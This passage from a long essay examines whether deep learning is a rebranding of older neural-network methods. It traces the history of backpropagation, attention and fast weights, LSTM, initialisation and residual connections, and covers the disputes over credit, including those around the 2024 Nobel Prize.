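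This recollection is limited evidence. The researcher was recalling a remark from more than five years earlier, and remembered the winning error rate as 17%, a little higher than Hinton does. LeCun was also hardly neutral, since he was claiming a victory for his own earlier work when he said that deep learning was the same as before, whereas critics say so to play it down. Still, the remark fits what he wrote in 2014 about supervised backpropagation, and the design of AlexNet, which had much more in common with his postcode reader than with the stack of Boltzmann machines from 2006.

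The term "deep learning" caught on as the name for a new way to train neural networks, but it became famous after researchers had largely gone back to the old way, with much bigger networks and some improvements.

### Was it a rebranding?

LeCun is the only one of the three researchers most closely associated with the name "deep learning" who openly calls it a rebranding. But he also gave the name some meaning in 2014, when he said that the "very idea of deep learning" was that future AI systems would be hierarchical. That describes a stack of layers but not how to train them.

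Bengio has defended depth on its merits. Cardon and colleagues quote a paper in which he and his co-authors argue that an AI has to "identify and disentangle the underlying explanatory factors" hidden in raw data, such as the pixels of an image. Their argument is close to the textbook definition that daemonmaker quoted, which also describes deep learning as a goal.

According to Haigh, Hinton used the name "deep learning" to refer to the many layers between input and output. Hinton's account of the history is close to what the critics say about the method. He told Mitchell that in the 1980s he and his colleagues thought they had solved everything, and that they were right except that they needed more data and computing power. He added that making the method efficient also required better kinds of units and designs such as the Transformer.

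Historians and sociologists have mostly sided with LeCun. Cardon and colleagues say the method that triumphed in 2012 was "nothing new" and credit its success to greater computing power and giant databases. But they think the researchers also had to persuade their field to judge methods by how well they predicted real data, and to stop asking for a proof that training would find the best solution. The contrast between deep and shallow was part of that campaign.

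In Communications of the ACM's *Artificial Intelligence Then and Now*, Haigh counts deep learning among the "new brands" that neural network researchers developed. He finds this unremarkable, because the computer industry routinely renames old ideas to make them exciting again. But he thinks the new name also covered new work. In his earlier column, he says that the groups around Hinton, LeCun, Bengio and Schmidhuber went far beyond applying backpropagation, and he gives convolutional networks and attention as examples.

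Katz (2017), in *Manufacturing an Artificial Intelligence Revolution*, objects to the name "artificial intelligence". He argues that technology companies helped to relabel the analysis of big data as AI, partly by hiring academics to run their new AI laboratories. The share of NIPS papers that mentioned artificial intelligence roughly doubled between 2005 and 2015, and mentions in the media and academic journals rose most sharply in 2013. This is decent evidence that the AI label spread quickly, but it doesn't show whether "deep learning" was a new name for old networks. Katz describes deep learning as the revival of an older tradition, now trained on big data.

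He does point out that people explained the revival by saying that computers had finally become powerful enough, and that they had said the same about the previous revival. In 1988 Seymour Papert, who had co-written an influential critique of early neural networks, mocked the story that weak computers had held neural networks back until powerful machines and new algorithms revived them. Papert accepted that computing power had played some part, but thought the enthusiasm also needed a sociological explanation. The parallel is a reason to doubt the story, but it doesn't show that it was false the second time. Opponents of neural networks could check AlexNet's lower error rate for themselves, and several changed their minds because of it.

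The labels have kept changing. *To have done with AI and Internet summer* (Galanos, 2023) describes AI being rebranded as "machine learning technology" in the years around ImageNet, while Katz describes data analysis being rebranded as AI. Haigh's account suggests how both could be true. He says the failures of symbolic AI had for years given the term "AI" a bad reputation, so researchers promoted neural networks as machine learning, deep learning or big data. In the 2020s they returned to "AI", which he attributes to the term's familiarity from films and novels.

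Hinton disliked the second change of name, when people began to call neural networks AI, much more than the first. When Galanos asked him about rebranding in the Edinburgh interview, he said that the change irritated him because neural networks and AI had been opposing approaches when he was young. He tried to get people to stop, but it was "hopeless", because politicians, funders and industry all wanted to call it AI. He complained that, as a result, when governments now set aside large sums for AI, the researchers who spent decades telling him that neural networks were nonsense can ask for a share.

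## Which parts of today's networks existed before 2000?

To find out how old deep learning is, we can date the parts of a current language model. David Ha of the company Sakana AI writes in the preface to Ha and Schmidhuber's *Munich 1991* (2026) that "virtually every core building block" of today's systems came from a single laboratory at the Technical University of Munich within a few months of 1991. Jürgen Schmidhuber led that laboratory, and he has argued for years that the field credits the wrong people for its main ideas.

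Schmidhuber's *Annotated History of Modern AI and Deep Learning* (2022) gives his own team a lot of space. He admits that this looks like a conflict of interest, but considers it his duty because he seems to know the history better than others do. His dates are still useful because most of them come with a publication that anyone can look up, and a reader can accept them without accepting his conclusions.

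### Where backpropagation came from

Backpropagation is much older than the Munich work. The idea of passing derivatives backwards comes from control theory, the study of how to steer machines and other changing systems. Liu's *backstory of backpropagation* gives the example of a driver who wants to stop at a particular spot while using the pedal as gently as possible. How hard the driver presses at one moment affects the car's speed and position at every later moment. An engineer works out these effects by starting at the end of the trip and using the derivatives for each moment to calculate those for the moment before. Backpropagation works the same way, but moves back through a network's layers instead of through time.

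Schmidhuber dates the first such method to Henry Kelley in 1960, followed by Arthur Bryson and Stuart Dreyfus. Their methods worked backward from each stage to the one before it. They didn't handle connections that skip a stage or save work when most possible connections were missing.

Seppo Linnainmaa described backpropagation in a 1970 master's thesis, written in Finnish, as a way to estimate the rounding error of an algorithm, according to *Differentiable Visual Computing* (2019). Schmidhuber's survey *Deep Learning in Neural Networks* (2014) calls this apparently the first explicit description of efficient backpropagation, but notes that Linnainmaa did not refer to neural networks. In 1980 Speelpenning wrote the first program that could take ordinary code and produce the backward calculation automatically, according to *Automatic differentiation in machine learning* (2015). Libraries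 such as PyTorch now do this for most people who train neural networks.

Paul Werbos brought backpropagation to neural networks. According to Liu, Werbos worked it out in 1971 but couldn't get it published until about 1982. Rumelhart reinvented it that same year without knowing about the earlier work, and the 1986 paper popularized it. Liu credits Werbos with both priority and paternity, meaning influence on later researchers, but credits Linnainmaa only with priority and Rumelhart only with paternity.

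Frank Rosenblatt had already used the phrase "back-propagating" errors in 1962, but for a different method. His units jumped between 0 and 1, so he had no slopes to calculate and instead made up rules for assigning errors to the hidden units. Liu finds it puzzling that nobody in Rosenblatt's generation discovered backpropagation. One of his guesses is that they thought real neurons were either on or off, and so never tried a smooth curve.

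In 2020, Schmidhuber objected to a prize that credited Hinton with inventing backpropagation. Hinton replied that he had never claimed to have invented it. Synced's *Who Invented Backpropagation?* (2020) quotes him as saying that Rumelhart invented it independently, "long after people in other fields had invented it". Hinton claims only to have shown clearly that it could learn interesting internal representations, which he says made it popular.

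This history supports Jordan's view that 1980s backpropagation was partly a rediscovery. *Differentiable Visual Computing* even says that an existing technique was "rebranded as backpropagation" when researchers applied it to neural networks. But Jordan's remark that Rumelhart had reinvented the chain rule leaves out backpropagation's efficiency. Leibniz wrote down the chain rule in 1676, and Schmidhuber points out that most ways of applying it to a large network are far less efficient than backpropagation.

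### Dating the other parts

The table covers the main parts of a language model like Trinity Large and the methods used to train it. It also includes convolution and self-play, which matter more for images and games.

| Part | Before 2000 | Since 2000 |
|---|---|---|
| Backpropagation | Kelley, 1960; Linnainmaa, 1970; Werbos, 1982; Rumelhart, Hinton and Williams, 1986 | Automatic in standard software |
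| Gradient descent on small samples | Robbins and Monro, 1951; Amari, for networks with several layers, 1967 | Same principle |
| Next-word prediction | Shannon, from word frequencies, 1948; Elman, with a neural network, 1990 | Large Transformers, from 2018 |
| Pretraining | Schmidhuber, 1991 | Hinton, Osindero and Teh, 2006; language models, from 2018 |
| Attention | Schmidhuber's fast weights, without the softmax, 1991 | Translation, 2014; Transformer, 2017 |
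| Residual connections | Hochreiter, 1991; LSTM, 1997 | Highway Networks and ResNet, 2015 |
| Mixture of experts | Jacobs, Jordan, Nowlan and Hinton, 1991 | Very large versions with few experts active, from 2017 |
| Adam | Momentum, 1964; separate step sizes for each weight, 1980s | Adam, 2014 |
| Muon | No close precursor | 2024 |
| Normalisation inside the network | Rescaling of the network's inputs | Batch normalisation, 2015; layer normalisation, 2016 |
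| Training on human preferences | Learning from rewards, but no close precursor | 2017; language models soon after |
| Training on automatic feedback | Williams's rule for learning from rewards, 1992 | Language models that practise on problems with checkable answers, 2020s |
| Convolution | Fukushima, 1979; Waibel, with backpropagation, 1987; LeCun, for images, 1989 | AlexNet, 2012 |
| Self-play | Samuel's draughts program, 1959; Tesauro's backgammon network, 1992 | AlphaGo Zero, 2017 |

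Two of the additions that helped AlexNet win in 2012 also predate 2000. Schmidhuber traces ReLUs to Kunihiko Fukushima in 1969, and dropout to Hanson's 1990 method for adding randomness to training. Schmidhuber's own group had won image-recognition contests with a similar network the year before AlexNet. He says in FastML's *Juergen Schmidhuber's answers from the Reddit AMA* that "none of the basic algorithms" behind that success "was younger than two decades".

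Some parts of today's networks existed before 2000 but served a different purpose. Michael Jordan, who called deep learning a rebranding, helped to introduce mixtures of experts in 1991. These were meant to let several small networks specialise in different kinds of example, while another network set the weight given to each one's output. Today's models use the same arrangement mainly to save computation. Trinity Large, for example, uses only a small fraction of its parameters for any one token, which would have been pointless in a network small enough to run in full.

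Pretraining existed before 2000, but it served a different purpose. In Schmidhuber's 1991 system, a recurrent network learned to predict its next input and passed only the inputs it had failed to predict to a second network, which did the same for a third, and so on. Each level therefore received a shorter sequence, and the top network could learn connections between events that were far apart in the original one. By 1993 the system could solve tasks with more than 1,000 successive steps. Language models also learn by predicting the next item, so Schmidhuber is right to call his system a precursor of the "P" in ChatGPT, which stands for "pretrained". But his networks made predictions to compress the data for a later task, while a language model's predictions produce the text its users read.

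The same 1991 report introduced distillation, in which one network learns to imitate another. Schmidhuber connects this technique with the distilled models DeepSeek released in 2025.

Other techniques have less direct precedents. Researchers knew before 2000 that rescaling a network's inputs helped, but rescaling the signals inside the network throughout training became common only after 2015. The training method Muon loosely resembles older methods that account for how weights interact, but none of them evens out the step as Muon does.

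Training on human preferences combines a learning rule from before 2000 with a newer source of reward. In 1992 Ronald Williams, a co-author of the 1986 paper, published a rule that makes a network more likely to repeat whatever earned it a reward. The rule works with any source of reward, including automatic checks of an answer and human judgments, but people are too slow to judge every attempt. In 2017 researchers at OpenAI and DeepMind asked people to compare pairs of short video clips, trained a second network to predict their choices, and used its predictions as the reward.

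### How attention works

Attention is the hardest part to date, because the answer depends on how much of the formula has to match. To process the word "it", for example, a model needs information about the noun that "it" refers to. An attention layer starts with the numbers that represent each token and multiplies them by three tables of trained weights. This gives three lists of numbers, or vectors, called the query q, the key k and the value v. The layer compares the current token's query with the key of every token so far. The better the match, the more of that token's value goes into the output y:

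y = Σᵢ aᵢ vᵢ  where  aᵢ = exp(kᵢ·q) / Σⱼ exp(kⱼ·q)

Here i and j run over the tokens up to the current one. The score kᵢ·q is a dot product, which multiplies the two vectors entry by entry and adds up the results. The second formula, the softmax, turns the scores into positive shares that add up to 1, so the output is a weighted average of the values. In practice the layer first divides each score by √d, where d is the number of entries in a key, but this doesn't affect the argument below.

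Schlag, Irie and Schmidhuber (2021), in *Linear Transformers Are Secretly Fast Weight Programmers*, ask what happens if we remove the softmax and use the raw scores as weights. The output becomes

y = Σᵢ vᵢ (kᵢ·q) = Σᵢ (vᵢ kᵢᵀ) q = W q  where  W = Σᵢ vᵢ kᵢᵀ

The term vᵢ kᵢᵀ is a table containing every product of an entry in vᵢ with an entry in kᵢ. The query is the same in every term, so we can take it outside the sum. The layer then no longer has to keep all the old keys and values. It can keep the single table W and update it for each new token:

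new W = W + v kᵀ

This is almost exactly what Schmidhuber published in 1991. His system had a slow network, trained by gradient descent, and a fast network whose weights changed while the system was running. For each input x, the slow network produced two vectors, a and b, and used them to reprogram the fast one:

new W = σ(W + a bᵀ)  and  y = (new W) x

The vector a corresponds to the value and b to the key. Unlike attention, the 1991 rule passes the table through a curve σ at each step and applies the table directly to the input, without first computing a query. If we leave out the curve and add the query, we get attention without the softmax.

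Schlag and colleagues list several precursors of the 1991 rule. These were memories that stored associations by adding up tables of products, including Karl Steinbuch's in 1961, Teuvo Kohonen's in 1972 and John Hopfield's in 1982. The designers of those systems fixed the rule and supplied the patterns, whereas Schmidhuber's network used gradient descent to learn what to store, as a Transformer does.

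### What the softmax adds

For example, suppose each key has two entries and each value is a single number. The first token has key (1, 0) and value 10, and the second has key (0, 1) and value 20. Then W is (10, 20), and the query (1, 0) returns 10, the first token's value.

Adding a third token with key (0.6, 0.8) and value 30 changes W to (28, 44), and the same query now returns 28. The third key overlaps with the first, so part of the third token's value is added to the answer. Schlag and colleagues explain that such overlap is unavoidable once there are more associations than entries in a key, because only d keys can be at right angles to one another in d dimensions.

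Without the softmax, a longer query doesn't help. With (10, 0), the scores are 10, 0 and 6, and the layer returns 280. With the softmax, the first token gets about 98% of the weight and the layer returns about 10.4, close to the stored value. The softmax exponentiates the scores, which turns a moderate lead in score into a much larger lead in weight, so the layer can pick out one token among many.

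The softmax also breaks the equivalence. Taking the query outside the sum worked because each score was a plain product of key and query. We can write the exponential as a series,

exp(k·q) = 1 + k·q + (k·q)²/2 + (k·q)³/6 + …

and the 1991 rule corresponds to the second term alone. Each of the other terms could have its own table, but the series never ends, so no table of finite size can do the work of the whole softmax. A standard Transformer therefore keeps every key and value. Its memory grows with the length of the text, and the number of comparisons grows with the square of the length.

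To reduce the computing resources required, researchers developed linear Transformers, which replace the exponential with a product of two simpler functions, one of the key and one of the query. These do reduce to a table that changes at each step. Schlag and colleagues show that they are formally equivalent to the fast-weight networks of the 1990s, apart from a division that keeps the output in scale.

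The connection also led to an improvement. Before storing a value, the network can look up what W already returns for that key and add only a correction. In the example, W returns 22 for the third key before the third token is stored, so the correction is 8 and W becomes (14.8, 26.4). The third key now returns exactly 30, and the first returns 14.8, which is much closer to the correct value of 10 than the earlier result of 28. This correction is a version of a rule that Bernard Widrow and Ted Hoff published in 1960.

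*Fast Weight Programming and Linear Transformers*, a recent review, describes networks with fast weights as an established family for language modelling. The 1991 rule is the direct ancestor of linear Transformers but only a partial ancestor of standard Transformers.

Standard attention resembles an older statistical method. In 1964 Elizbar Nadaraya and Geoffrey Watson independently proposed predicting a value by averaging the values of known examples, with more weight on those similar to the new one. If all the key vectors have the same length, softmax attention is exactly this method with a bell-shaped measure of similarity. Unlike the 1964 method, which compares the raw data, a Transformer learns which features to compare.

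### The disputes over credit

Schmidhuber now calls the 1991 system "the first kind of Transformer". This gives an old method the name of a new one, the reverse of the renaming that critics complain about. The name is fair for linear Transformers, but readers could easily take it to mean that the 2017 design already existed in 1991.

In a June 2026 assessment in *Five Months in Munich*, akmaier accepts the mathematical link between fast weights and linear attention, but also credits the 2017 paper with finding a combination that worked on real text, including the softmax, several attention calculations side by side, information about word order, and a layout that suited the hardware. The Transformer also dropped recurrence, which Schlag and colleagues mention as an advantage because it lets the model process all the positions in a text at once during training.

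Schmidhuber has made similar claims about other parts. *Who invented deep residual learning?* (Schmidhuber, 2025) traces residual connections to the 1991 thesis of his student Sepp Hochreiter. LeCun has answered such claims by saying that Schmidhuber thinks anyone with "the germ of an idea" should get credit for everything that follows. Schmidhuber replied, according to Analytics India Magazine, that facts such as publication dates settle priority in science.

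That reply answers a slightly different question. Einstein gets credit for relativity and the engineers get credit for GPS, which is close to LeCun's point. Schmidhuber's own rule allows for this. Synced quotes him as saying in 2015 that the inventor of a method should get credit for inventing it and the populariser for popularising it, and that anyone who reinvents something should acknowledge the earlier work after learning about it.

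The argument became much angrier in 2024, when the Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences (2024) gave the Nobel Prize in Physics to Hopfield and Hinton for work that "enable[s] machine learning with artificial neural networks". It honoured Hopfield for a memory that can store and reconstruct patterns, and Hinton for the Boltzmann machine, a method that finds properties in data by itself.

In a reply to Bradford's *IAIFI Research Panel* (2025), an announcement of a discussion about Hopfield and Hinton's Nobel Prize, Schmidhuber called the award "a Nobel Prize for plagiarism". He argued that Shun-Ichi Amari had published essentially the same memory network as Hopfield's in 1972, and that Hopfield cited some of Amari's later papers but not that one. He credited Hopfield with analysing how much the network could store and with showing that it settles down when its units update one at a time. He also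 argued that Hinton's Boltzmann machine paper failed to cite earlier networks that had learned internal representations. Alexey Ivakhnenko and Valentin Lapa had trained networks layer by layer from 1965, and one of these had eight layers by 1971. Amari had trained hidden layers by gradient descent in 1967. Schmidhuber allowed that some of the omissions may have been unintentional, but he objected that the laureates did not correct them later.

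Grossberg also claimed priority. In a mailing-list post, *Some scientific history that I experienced relevant to the recent Nobel Prizes*, he said that he had introduced the model in Hopfield's 1984 paper years before Hopfield did, and that several people had developed backpropagation before Hinton. Sara Solla, a neuroscientist, replied that he had ignored Hopfield's more important 1982 paper, and that the prize honoured Hinton for the Boltzmann machine, not backpropagation. She also noted that the journal received Grossberg's main paper on the subject, written with Michael Cohen, several months after Hopfield's 1982 paper appeared. Grossberg answered that he and Cohen had first submitted it in 1980 to another journal, which then stopped publishing.

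Solla's point about backpropagation is correct, and it limits what we can learn about deep learning from the dispute. Current language models contain neither Hopfield's network nor a Boltzmann machine. Schmidhuber himself says that backpropagation is much more important to modern AI than either.

Other objections concern people the prize left out. According to a 2024 commentary in Fortune, Hinton deserved the prize, but the attention paid to him had overshadowed Werbos and Amari. Marcus defends Werbos's priority in *Two Nobel Prizes for AI, and Two Paths Forward* and says that Werbos marketed his work badly. He adds that even Hanson, who has long defended Hinton, agreed that the prize committee didn't know the history very well. Grossberg also blames marketing for researchers citing Hopfield more often than him.

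### When is a precursor the same invention?

The 1986 paper showed that following the slopes can produce useful hidden units, which knowing how to calculate them doesn't guarantee, so "marketing" is not a fair description of what it added. Besides the symmetry network, Rumelhart and his co-authors trained one on the relationships in two family trees, and its hidden units learned to represent features it hadn't been given, such as a person's generation. Hinton's biography at the University of Toronto describes him as the first to use backpropagation to learn word vectors, which every language model now does. Schmidhuber accepts that the 1986 experiments demonstrated useful representations, though he says Amari's network had learned some about two decades earlier.

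People who disagree about credit often use different tests. One test is whether the equation is the same, which dates backpropagation to 1970 at the latest and linear attention to 1991. But this test can also give much earlier dates. In 1805, Adrien-Marie Legendre published the method of least squares for fitting a line to data. Schmidhuber counts it as the first neural network because a linear network with no hidden layers does the same calculation. The calculation is the same, but that does not make language models a 19th-century technology.

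Another test is whether people used the equation for the same purpose. By this test, backpropagation began with Werbos rather than Linnainmaa, who was studying rounding errors. The mixtures of experts of 1991 also count as different from today's.

The strictest test is whether somebody has shown that the method works on the problem in question. By this test, backpropagation dates from 1986, for small networks. Attention dates from 2014 as an addition to recurrent translation networks, and from 2017 as the basis of a network without recurrence. This test shows when a method became useful, but it can be unfair to inventors whose methods needed computers that did not exist in their lifetime.

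The equation is the right test of the repackaging argument, because the critics claim that the method is the same, not that earlier researchers got the same results from it. The dates only partly support this claim. The 1986 networks had backpropagation, gradient descent, momentum and learned representations. They did not have attention, mixtures of experts, residual connections or pretraining, all of which Schmidhuber and others date to 1991 or later. If Schmidhuber is right about everything, most of the parts of a modern language model are more than 30 years old, but many of them are newer than the 1980s networks it supposedly repackages.

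## Why did many-layered networks train badly at first, and what changed?

Several of the newer parts of today's networks exist because networks with many layers used to be very hard to train. Backpropagation computes the right slopes at any depth, but for years adding layers usually didn't help. In the lecture slides *Introduction to Deep Learning & Deep Belief Nets* (2015), Hinton recalls that by the 1990s machine learning researchers had largely given up on backpropagation because it didn't seem able to make good use of several hidden layers, except in convolutional networks and their close relatives, and because it didn't work well in recurrent networks. Both failures had a lot to do with what happens to the error signal as it travels backward through the network.

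### The vanishing gradient

The backward pass multiplies in a weight and a slope at every layer. In a chain with one unit per layer, a signal that travels back through ten layers becomes

δ at the bottom = δ at the top × (σ′₁w₁) × (σ′₂w₂) × … × (σ′₁₀w₁₀)

The slope of a sigmoid, σ′, is never more than 0.25. If every weight is 1, each layer multiplies the error signal by at most a quarter as it passes down the network, so after ten layers at most 1/1,048,576 of it is left. This shrinking is called the vanishing gradient. The upper layers still learn, but the lower layers barely change, so the upper layers have to work with roughly what the lower ones computed before training began.

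Larger weights don't fully make up for the small slopes. A weight of 4 would cancel a slope of 0.25, but a larger weight also pushes the unit it feeds towards the flat part of its curve, which reduces the slope that the weight is multiplied by. Suppose a unit without a bias receives 0.5 from the unit below. The slope times the weight is about 0.24 with a weight of 1, peaks at about 0.45 with a weight near 3, and falls to 0.07 with a weight of 10, so the signal shrinks by more than half at every layer even with the best weight.

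Hochreiter (1991) analysed the problem in recurrent networks in *Untersuchungen zu dynamischen neuronalen Netzen*, a diploma thesis that Schmidhuber supervised. A recurrent network that reads 100 items behaves like a network with 100 layers that all share the same weights, so an error signal passing back through all of them is multiplied by 100 factors. One of Hochreiter's examples is a network that steers a vehicle through a maze and gets an error signal only when the vehicle reaches a dead end. Learning requires tracing the error back to the wrong turn, which may have come many steps earlier.

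*Long Short-Term Memory* (Hochreiter and Schmidhuber, 1997) restates the German thesis's analysis in English and rules out two other simple fixes. Adding more units gives the signal more paths, but their contributions can have opposite signs and cancel. A higher learning rate strengthens the signals from recent and distant steps in equal proportion. Because a recurrent network uses the same weights at every step, each weight's slope is the sum of the contributions from all steps, and the recent ones still outweigh the distant ones. If the factors are larger than 1, the signal grows exponentially instead and training becomes unstable.

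Yoshua Bengio, Patrice Simard and Paolo Frasconi published a very similar analysis in 1994, three years after Hochreiter's. A follow-up paper, *Hierarchical Recurrent Neural Networks for Long-term Dependencies*, traces the difficulty to the same source, a long product with one factor per time step. Each factor is a matrix because each step has many units. Later researchers often cite the 1994 paper for the problem, as Pascanu, Mikolov and Bengio (2013) do in *On the difficulty of training recurrent neural networks*. Hochreiter's earlier work was easy to miss because it was a student thesis in German.

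### A memory that adds

Hochreiter and Schmidhuber looked for a unit that would pass the error signal back through time unchanged. For that, the slope of its curve times the weight of its connection to itself must always equal 1. The simplest solution is a unit with no curve at all and a self-connection fixed at 1. The unit keeps its value s from one step to the next, and the network can only add to it:

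new s = old s + i × g

Here g is the new information and i is a number between 0 and 1. If the old value changes by a small amount, the new value changes by the same amount. Each step therefore contributes a factor of exactly 1, and the product over a thousand steps is still 1.

On its own, a unit like this works only on simple problems. Its incoming weight has to let an important input into the memory and then keep out the unimportant ones that follow, so training pushes the weight in opposite directions. Its outgoing weight has a similar conflict. Hochreiter and Schmidhuber therefore added gates, small units that learn when to open and close access to the memory. Their design, called long short-term memory (LSTM), learned to connect events more than 1,000 steps apart, even with noise in between.

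They also found that several test problems from earlier papers were too simple. Trying random weights until a network got every training sequence right solved them faster than the learning methods those papers proposed. LSTM's results on harder problems, where guessing is hopeless, are therefore much better evidence that it works.

### Bringing the factors closer to one

LSTM keeps its signal intact across time steps. Networks that stack many different layers needed other remedies, and the cheapest is to choose the starting weights with care. Suppose a layer has n units and its weights begin as random numbers with an average of 0 and a standard deviation of s. When the δ's pass back through those weights, their typical size changes by a factor of about

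s × √n × typical slope of the curve

so a designer can choose s to make this factor 1. With sigmoids that is awkward. A layer of 1,000 units would need a standard deviation of at least 0.126, and weights of that size push many of the units onto the flat parts of their curves, where the slope is far below 0.25.

Hinton's slides describe deep networks with rectified linear units, or ReLUs, as "much easier to train". A ReLU has a slope of exactly 1 when its sum is positive and 0 when it is negative, so along any path of active units, the product depends only on the weights. If about half the units are active, the factor is 1 when s is √(2/n), or about 0.045 for 1,000 units. However, a unit that stays at zero for every example passes nothing back, and the weights can still make the product too large or too small.

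Good starting weights fix the factors only at the start, because training then changes the weights. Batch normalisation rescales the signals inside the network throughout training, so that they have a standard average and spread over each batch of examples. If all the weights into a layer double, the rescaling halves the result, and the layers above receive the same signals as before.

He, Zhang and colleagues (2015) write in *Deep Residual Learning for Image Recognition* that better starting weights and normalisation had largely dealt with the vanishing gradient, allowing networks with tens of layers to begin learning. They measured the backward signals in their own networks with batch normalisation and found that their sizes were healthy.

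### An old algorithm on a graphics card

It was still possible that none of this had been necessary, and that deep networks had only needed more training time. Cireşan, Meier and colleagues, including Schmidhuber, tested this in *Deep Big Simple Neural Nets Excel on Handwritten Digit Recognition* (2010). Deep networks were then usually trained with convolution, which leaves far fewer weights to learn, or with the layer-by-layer pretraining of 2006. They used neither, and instead connected every unit to every unit in the next layer and trained with ordinary backpropagation, without momentum.

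The task was MNIST, a standard set of 60,000 training images and 10,000 test images of handwritten digits. The best of their five networks had five hidden layers and 12.11 million weights. It misread 35 of the test digits (0.35%), and its second-ranked answer was correct for 30 of those. The previous records were 0.39%, from a convolutional network with pretraining, and 0.40%, from one without it. A year later, Cireşan, Meier and colleagues (2011) reached 0.31% by combining several such networks in *Handwritten Digit Recognition with a Committee of Deep Neural Nets on GPUs*.

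Altered training images and a graphics card made the 2010 result possible. Before each pass through the training images, a program rotated, stretched and warped all of them slightly, so the network rarely trained on the same image twice. The graphics card ran the network about 40 times faster than an ordinary processor. The best network trained for 114.5 hours, which would have been roughly six months without the card. Cireşan and colleagues called backpropagation "the ancient algorithm" and suggested that progress in hardware may matter more than progress in algorithms, although they expected methods that combine the two to prevail.

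This is the best experimental evidence for the critics' view that deep learning is old backpropagation on faster machines, but the networks weren't quite the same as those of 1986. They replaced the sigmoid with a curve from a 1998 paper by LeCun and colleagues, 1.7159 × tanh(0.6666z), which has a slope of about 1.14 at its steepest point. Their starting weights were random numbers between −0.05 and 0.05. By the formula above, a layer of 1,000 such units multiplies the backward signal by about 1.04 when the units are near the middle of their curves, and by somewhat less when they aren't. With sigmoids and the same starting weights, the factor would be at most 0.23. One of the five networks had nine hidden layers of 1,000 units. With sigmoids, its backward signal would have become more than 100,000 times weaker between the top hidden layer and the bottom one.

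So this "plain" network already had a better kind of unit and well-sized starting weights, both available since the 1990s. The experiment also gives little evidence about much deeper networks. The network with nine hidden layers had an error rate of 0.44%, worse than the best network with five, though it had about a quarter fewer weights.

### Deeper networks that did worse

Kaiming He and colleagues found the next problem in deeper networks. They trained convolutional networks on CIFAR-10, a set of 50,000 small training images in ten classes, with ReLUs, carefully chosen starting weights and batch normalisation. A network with 56 layers made more errors on new images than one with 20. It also made more errors on the images it had trained on, so it was failing to learn them rather than overfitting, which means learning the quirks of the training examples.

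That is odd, because a deeper network can in principle always do at least as well. If you added 36 layers to the trained 20-layer network, and each passed its input on unchanged, the resulting 56-layer network would have exactly the same error. Gradient descent didn't find that solution or any other as good.

*Identity Matters in Deep Learning* (2016) points to one reason. The starting weights of an ordinary layer are spread around zero, and with all its weights at zero the layer outputs zero and wipes out everything the layers below have worked out. To pass its input on unchanged, it has to learn a precise set of weights. He and colleagues removed the need for this by adding each block's input to its output:

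y = x + F(x)

The block's layers, usually two or three, compute F. If their weights are zero, F(x) is zero and the block outputs x unchanged. The layers only have to learn how the output should differ from x. The shortcut that carries x around them is called a residual connection, and it adds no parameters and almost no computation.

With residual connections, the deeper networks did better. On CIFAR-10, the test error fell from 8.75% with 20 layers to 6.97% with 56. A 110-layer network had an error above 60% without the connections and averaged 6.61% with them. On ImageNet, the set of photographs from the 2012 competition, adding layers also raised the error without residual connections and lowered it with them. The table gives the share of images for which a network's top prediction was wrong.

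| Network | 18 layers | 34 layers |
|---|---|---|
| Without residual connections | 27.94% | 28.54% |
| With residual connections | 27.88% | 25.03% |

The plain and residual 34-layer networks had the same number of parameters, used the same training data and needed practically the same computation, so faster hardware can't explain the difference. When He and colleagues trained the plain networks for three times as long, the problem remained. A combination of six residual networks, the deepest with 152 layers, won the 2015 ImageNet competition.

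Adding layers to a residual network did not always improve it. A network with 1,202 layers got its training error below 0.1%, but its test error was 7.93%, worse than with 110 layers. Kaiming He and colleagues put this down to overfitting, since the network was very large for such a small set of images.

### What the shortcut does to the product

A residual connection changes each factor in the backward product from F′ to 1 + F′, where F′ is the slope of the block's own layers. If F′ is 0.1 in each of ten blocks, the signal grows to about 2.6 times its original size (1.1¹⁰) with residual connections, instead of shrinking to a ten-billionth of it (0.1¹⁰). If F′ is −0.1, the signal with residual connections shrinks only to about a third of its original size (0.9¹⁰).

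In *Identity Mappings in Deep Residual Networks*, He, Zhang and colleagues (2016) write the output of a stack of blocks as the original input plus everything the blocks have added. One part of the error signal therefore reaches every block without passing through any weights. The rest of the signal could cancel this part only if it were exactly its negative, which is unlikely for every example in a batch.

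They tested this by altering the shortcuts in a 110-layer network with 54 blocks, whose normal error on CIFAR-10 was 6.61%. When they halved the signal on every shortcut, the part that travelled only through shortcuts shrank by a factor of 2⁵⁴, about 18 quadrillion, and the error rose above 20%, which they counted as a failure. When they also halved the output of the blocks, the error was 12.35%. They then replaced the plain shortcuts with trainable ones, which could have learned to pass the signal on unchanged. The error was 12.22%, and the network also did worse on its training images, even though it could represent more than the original, so the problem was in the training. With plain shortcuts and a slightly different order of operations inside the blocks, they trained a network of 1,001 layers to an error of 4.62%.

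This explanation is hard to reconcile with the 2015 paper, in which He and colleagues argued that vanishing gradients were unlikely to be the cause because the backward signals in the plain networks were of a healthy size. They guessed that very deep plain networks learn exponentially slowly, and left the reason for later work. The two papers are compatible if passing through dozens of layers of weights can make a signal a poor guide without weakening it, but neither experiment tests this.

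Residual connections don't always solve the problem completely. *Identity Connections in Residual Nets Improve Noise Stability* (2019) reports a similar comparison with simplified networks. Going from 32 to 44 layers multiplied the training error by 3.54 without residual connections and by 1.51 with them. The 44-layer network without residual connections needed a learning rate ten times smaller to train at all, which may account for part of the difference.

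### Hinton's list

Hinton has changed his mind about what went wrong in the 1980s. In the summary of an earlier talk, *Deep Learning for Images, Soundwaves, and Character Strings*, he said that deep networks fell out of favour because labelled data were scarce and good weights were hard to find, and that pretraining could overcome both problems. By the time of his 2015 slides he had decided that "we all drew the wrong conclusions about why it failed", and he gave four reasons:

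1. The labelled datasets were thousands of times too small.
2. The computers were millions of times too slow.
3. Researchers set the starting weights "in a stupid way".
4. They used the wrong type of nonlinear unit.

Pretraining isn't on the list, and the slides say that training can find good weights without it.

The figure for computers is plausible. Cireşan and colleagues estimated that computing power per euro had been growing by a factor of 100 to 1,000 each decade, which comes to a factor of between 60,000 and 16 million from 1986 to 2010. The figure for data is, if anything, too low. Hinton told Mitchell that his 1986 network for family relationships had 104 training examples and 8 test examples. He also said that deep networks succeeded at speech recognition in 2009, three years before AlexNet, because a US defence research programme had paid for datasets with millions of examples.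 He admits that speech is also an easier problem than vision, so data may not fully explain why speech recognition succeeded first.

The first two reasons fit the view that deep learning is the old method with more resources. The other two are faults in the networks themselves, though small ones that take a few lines of code to fix. But the list dates from January 2015, before batch normalisation and residual connections appeared, so it explains why a network like AlexNet, with seven hidden layers, did not appear until 2012, but not how researchers later trained one with 152.

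### Repairs or discoveries?

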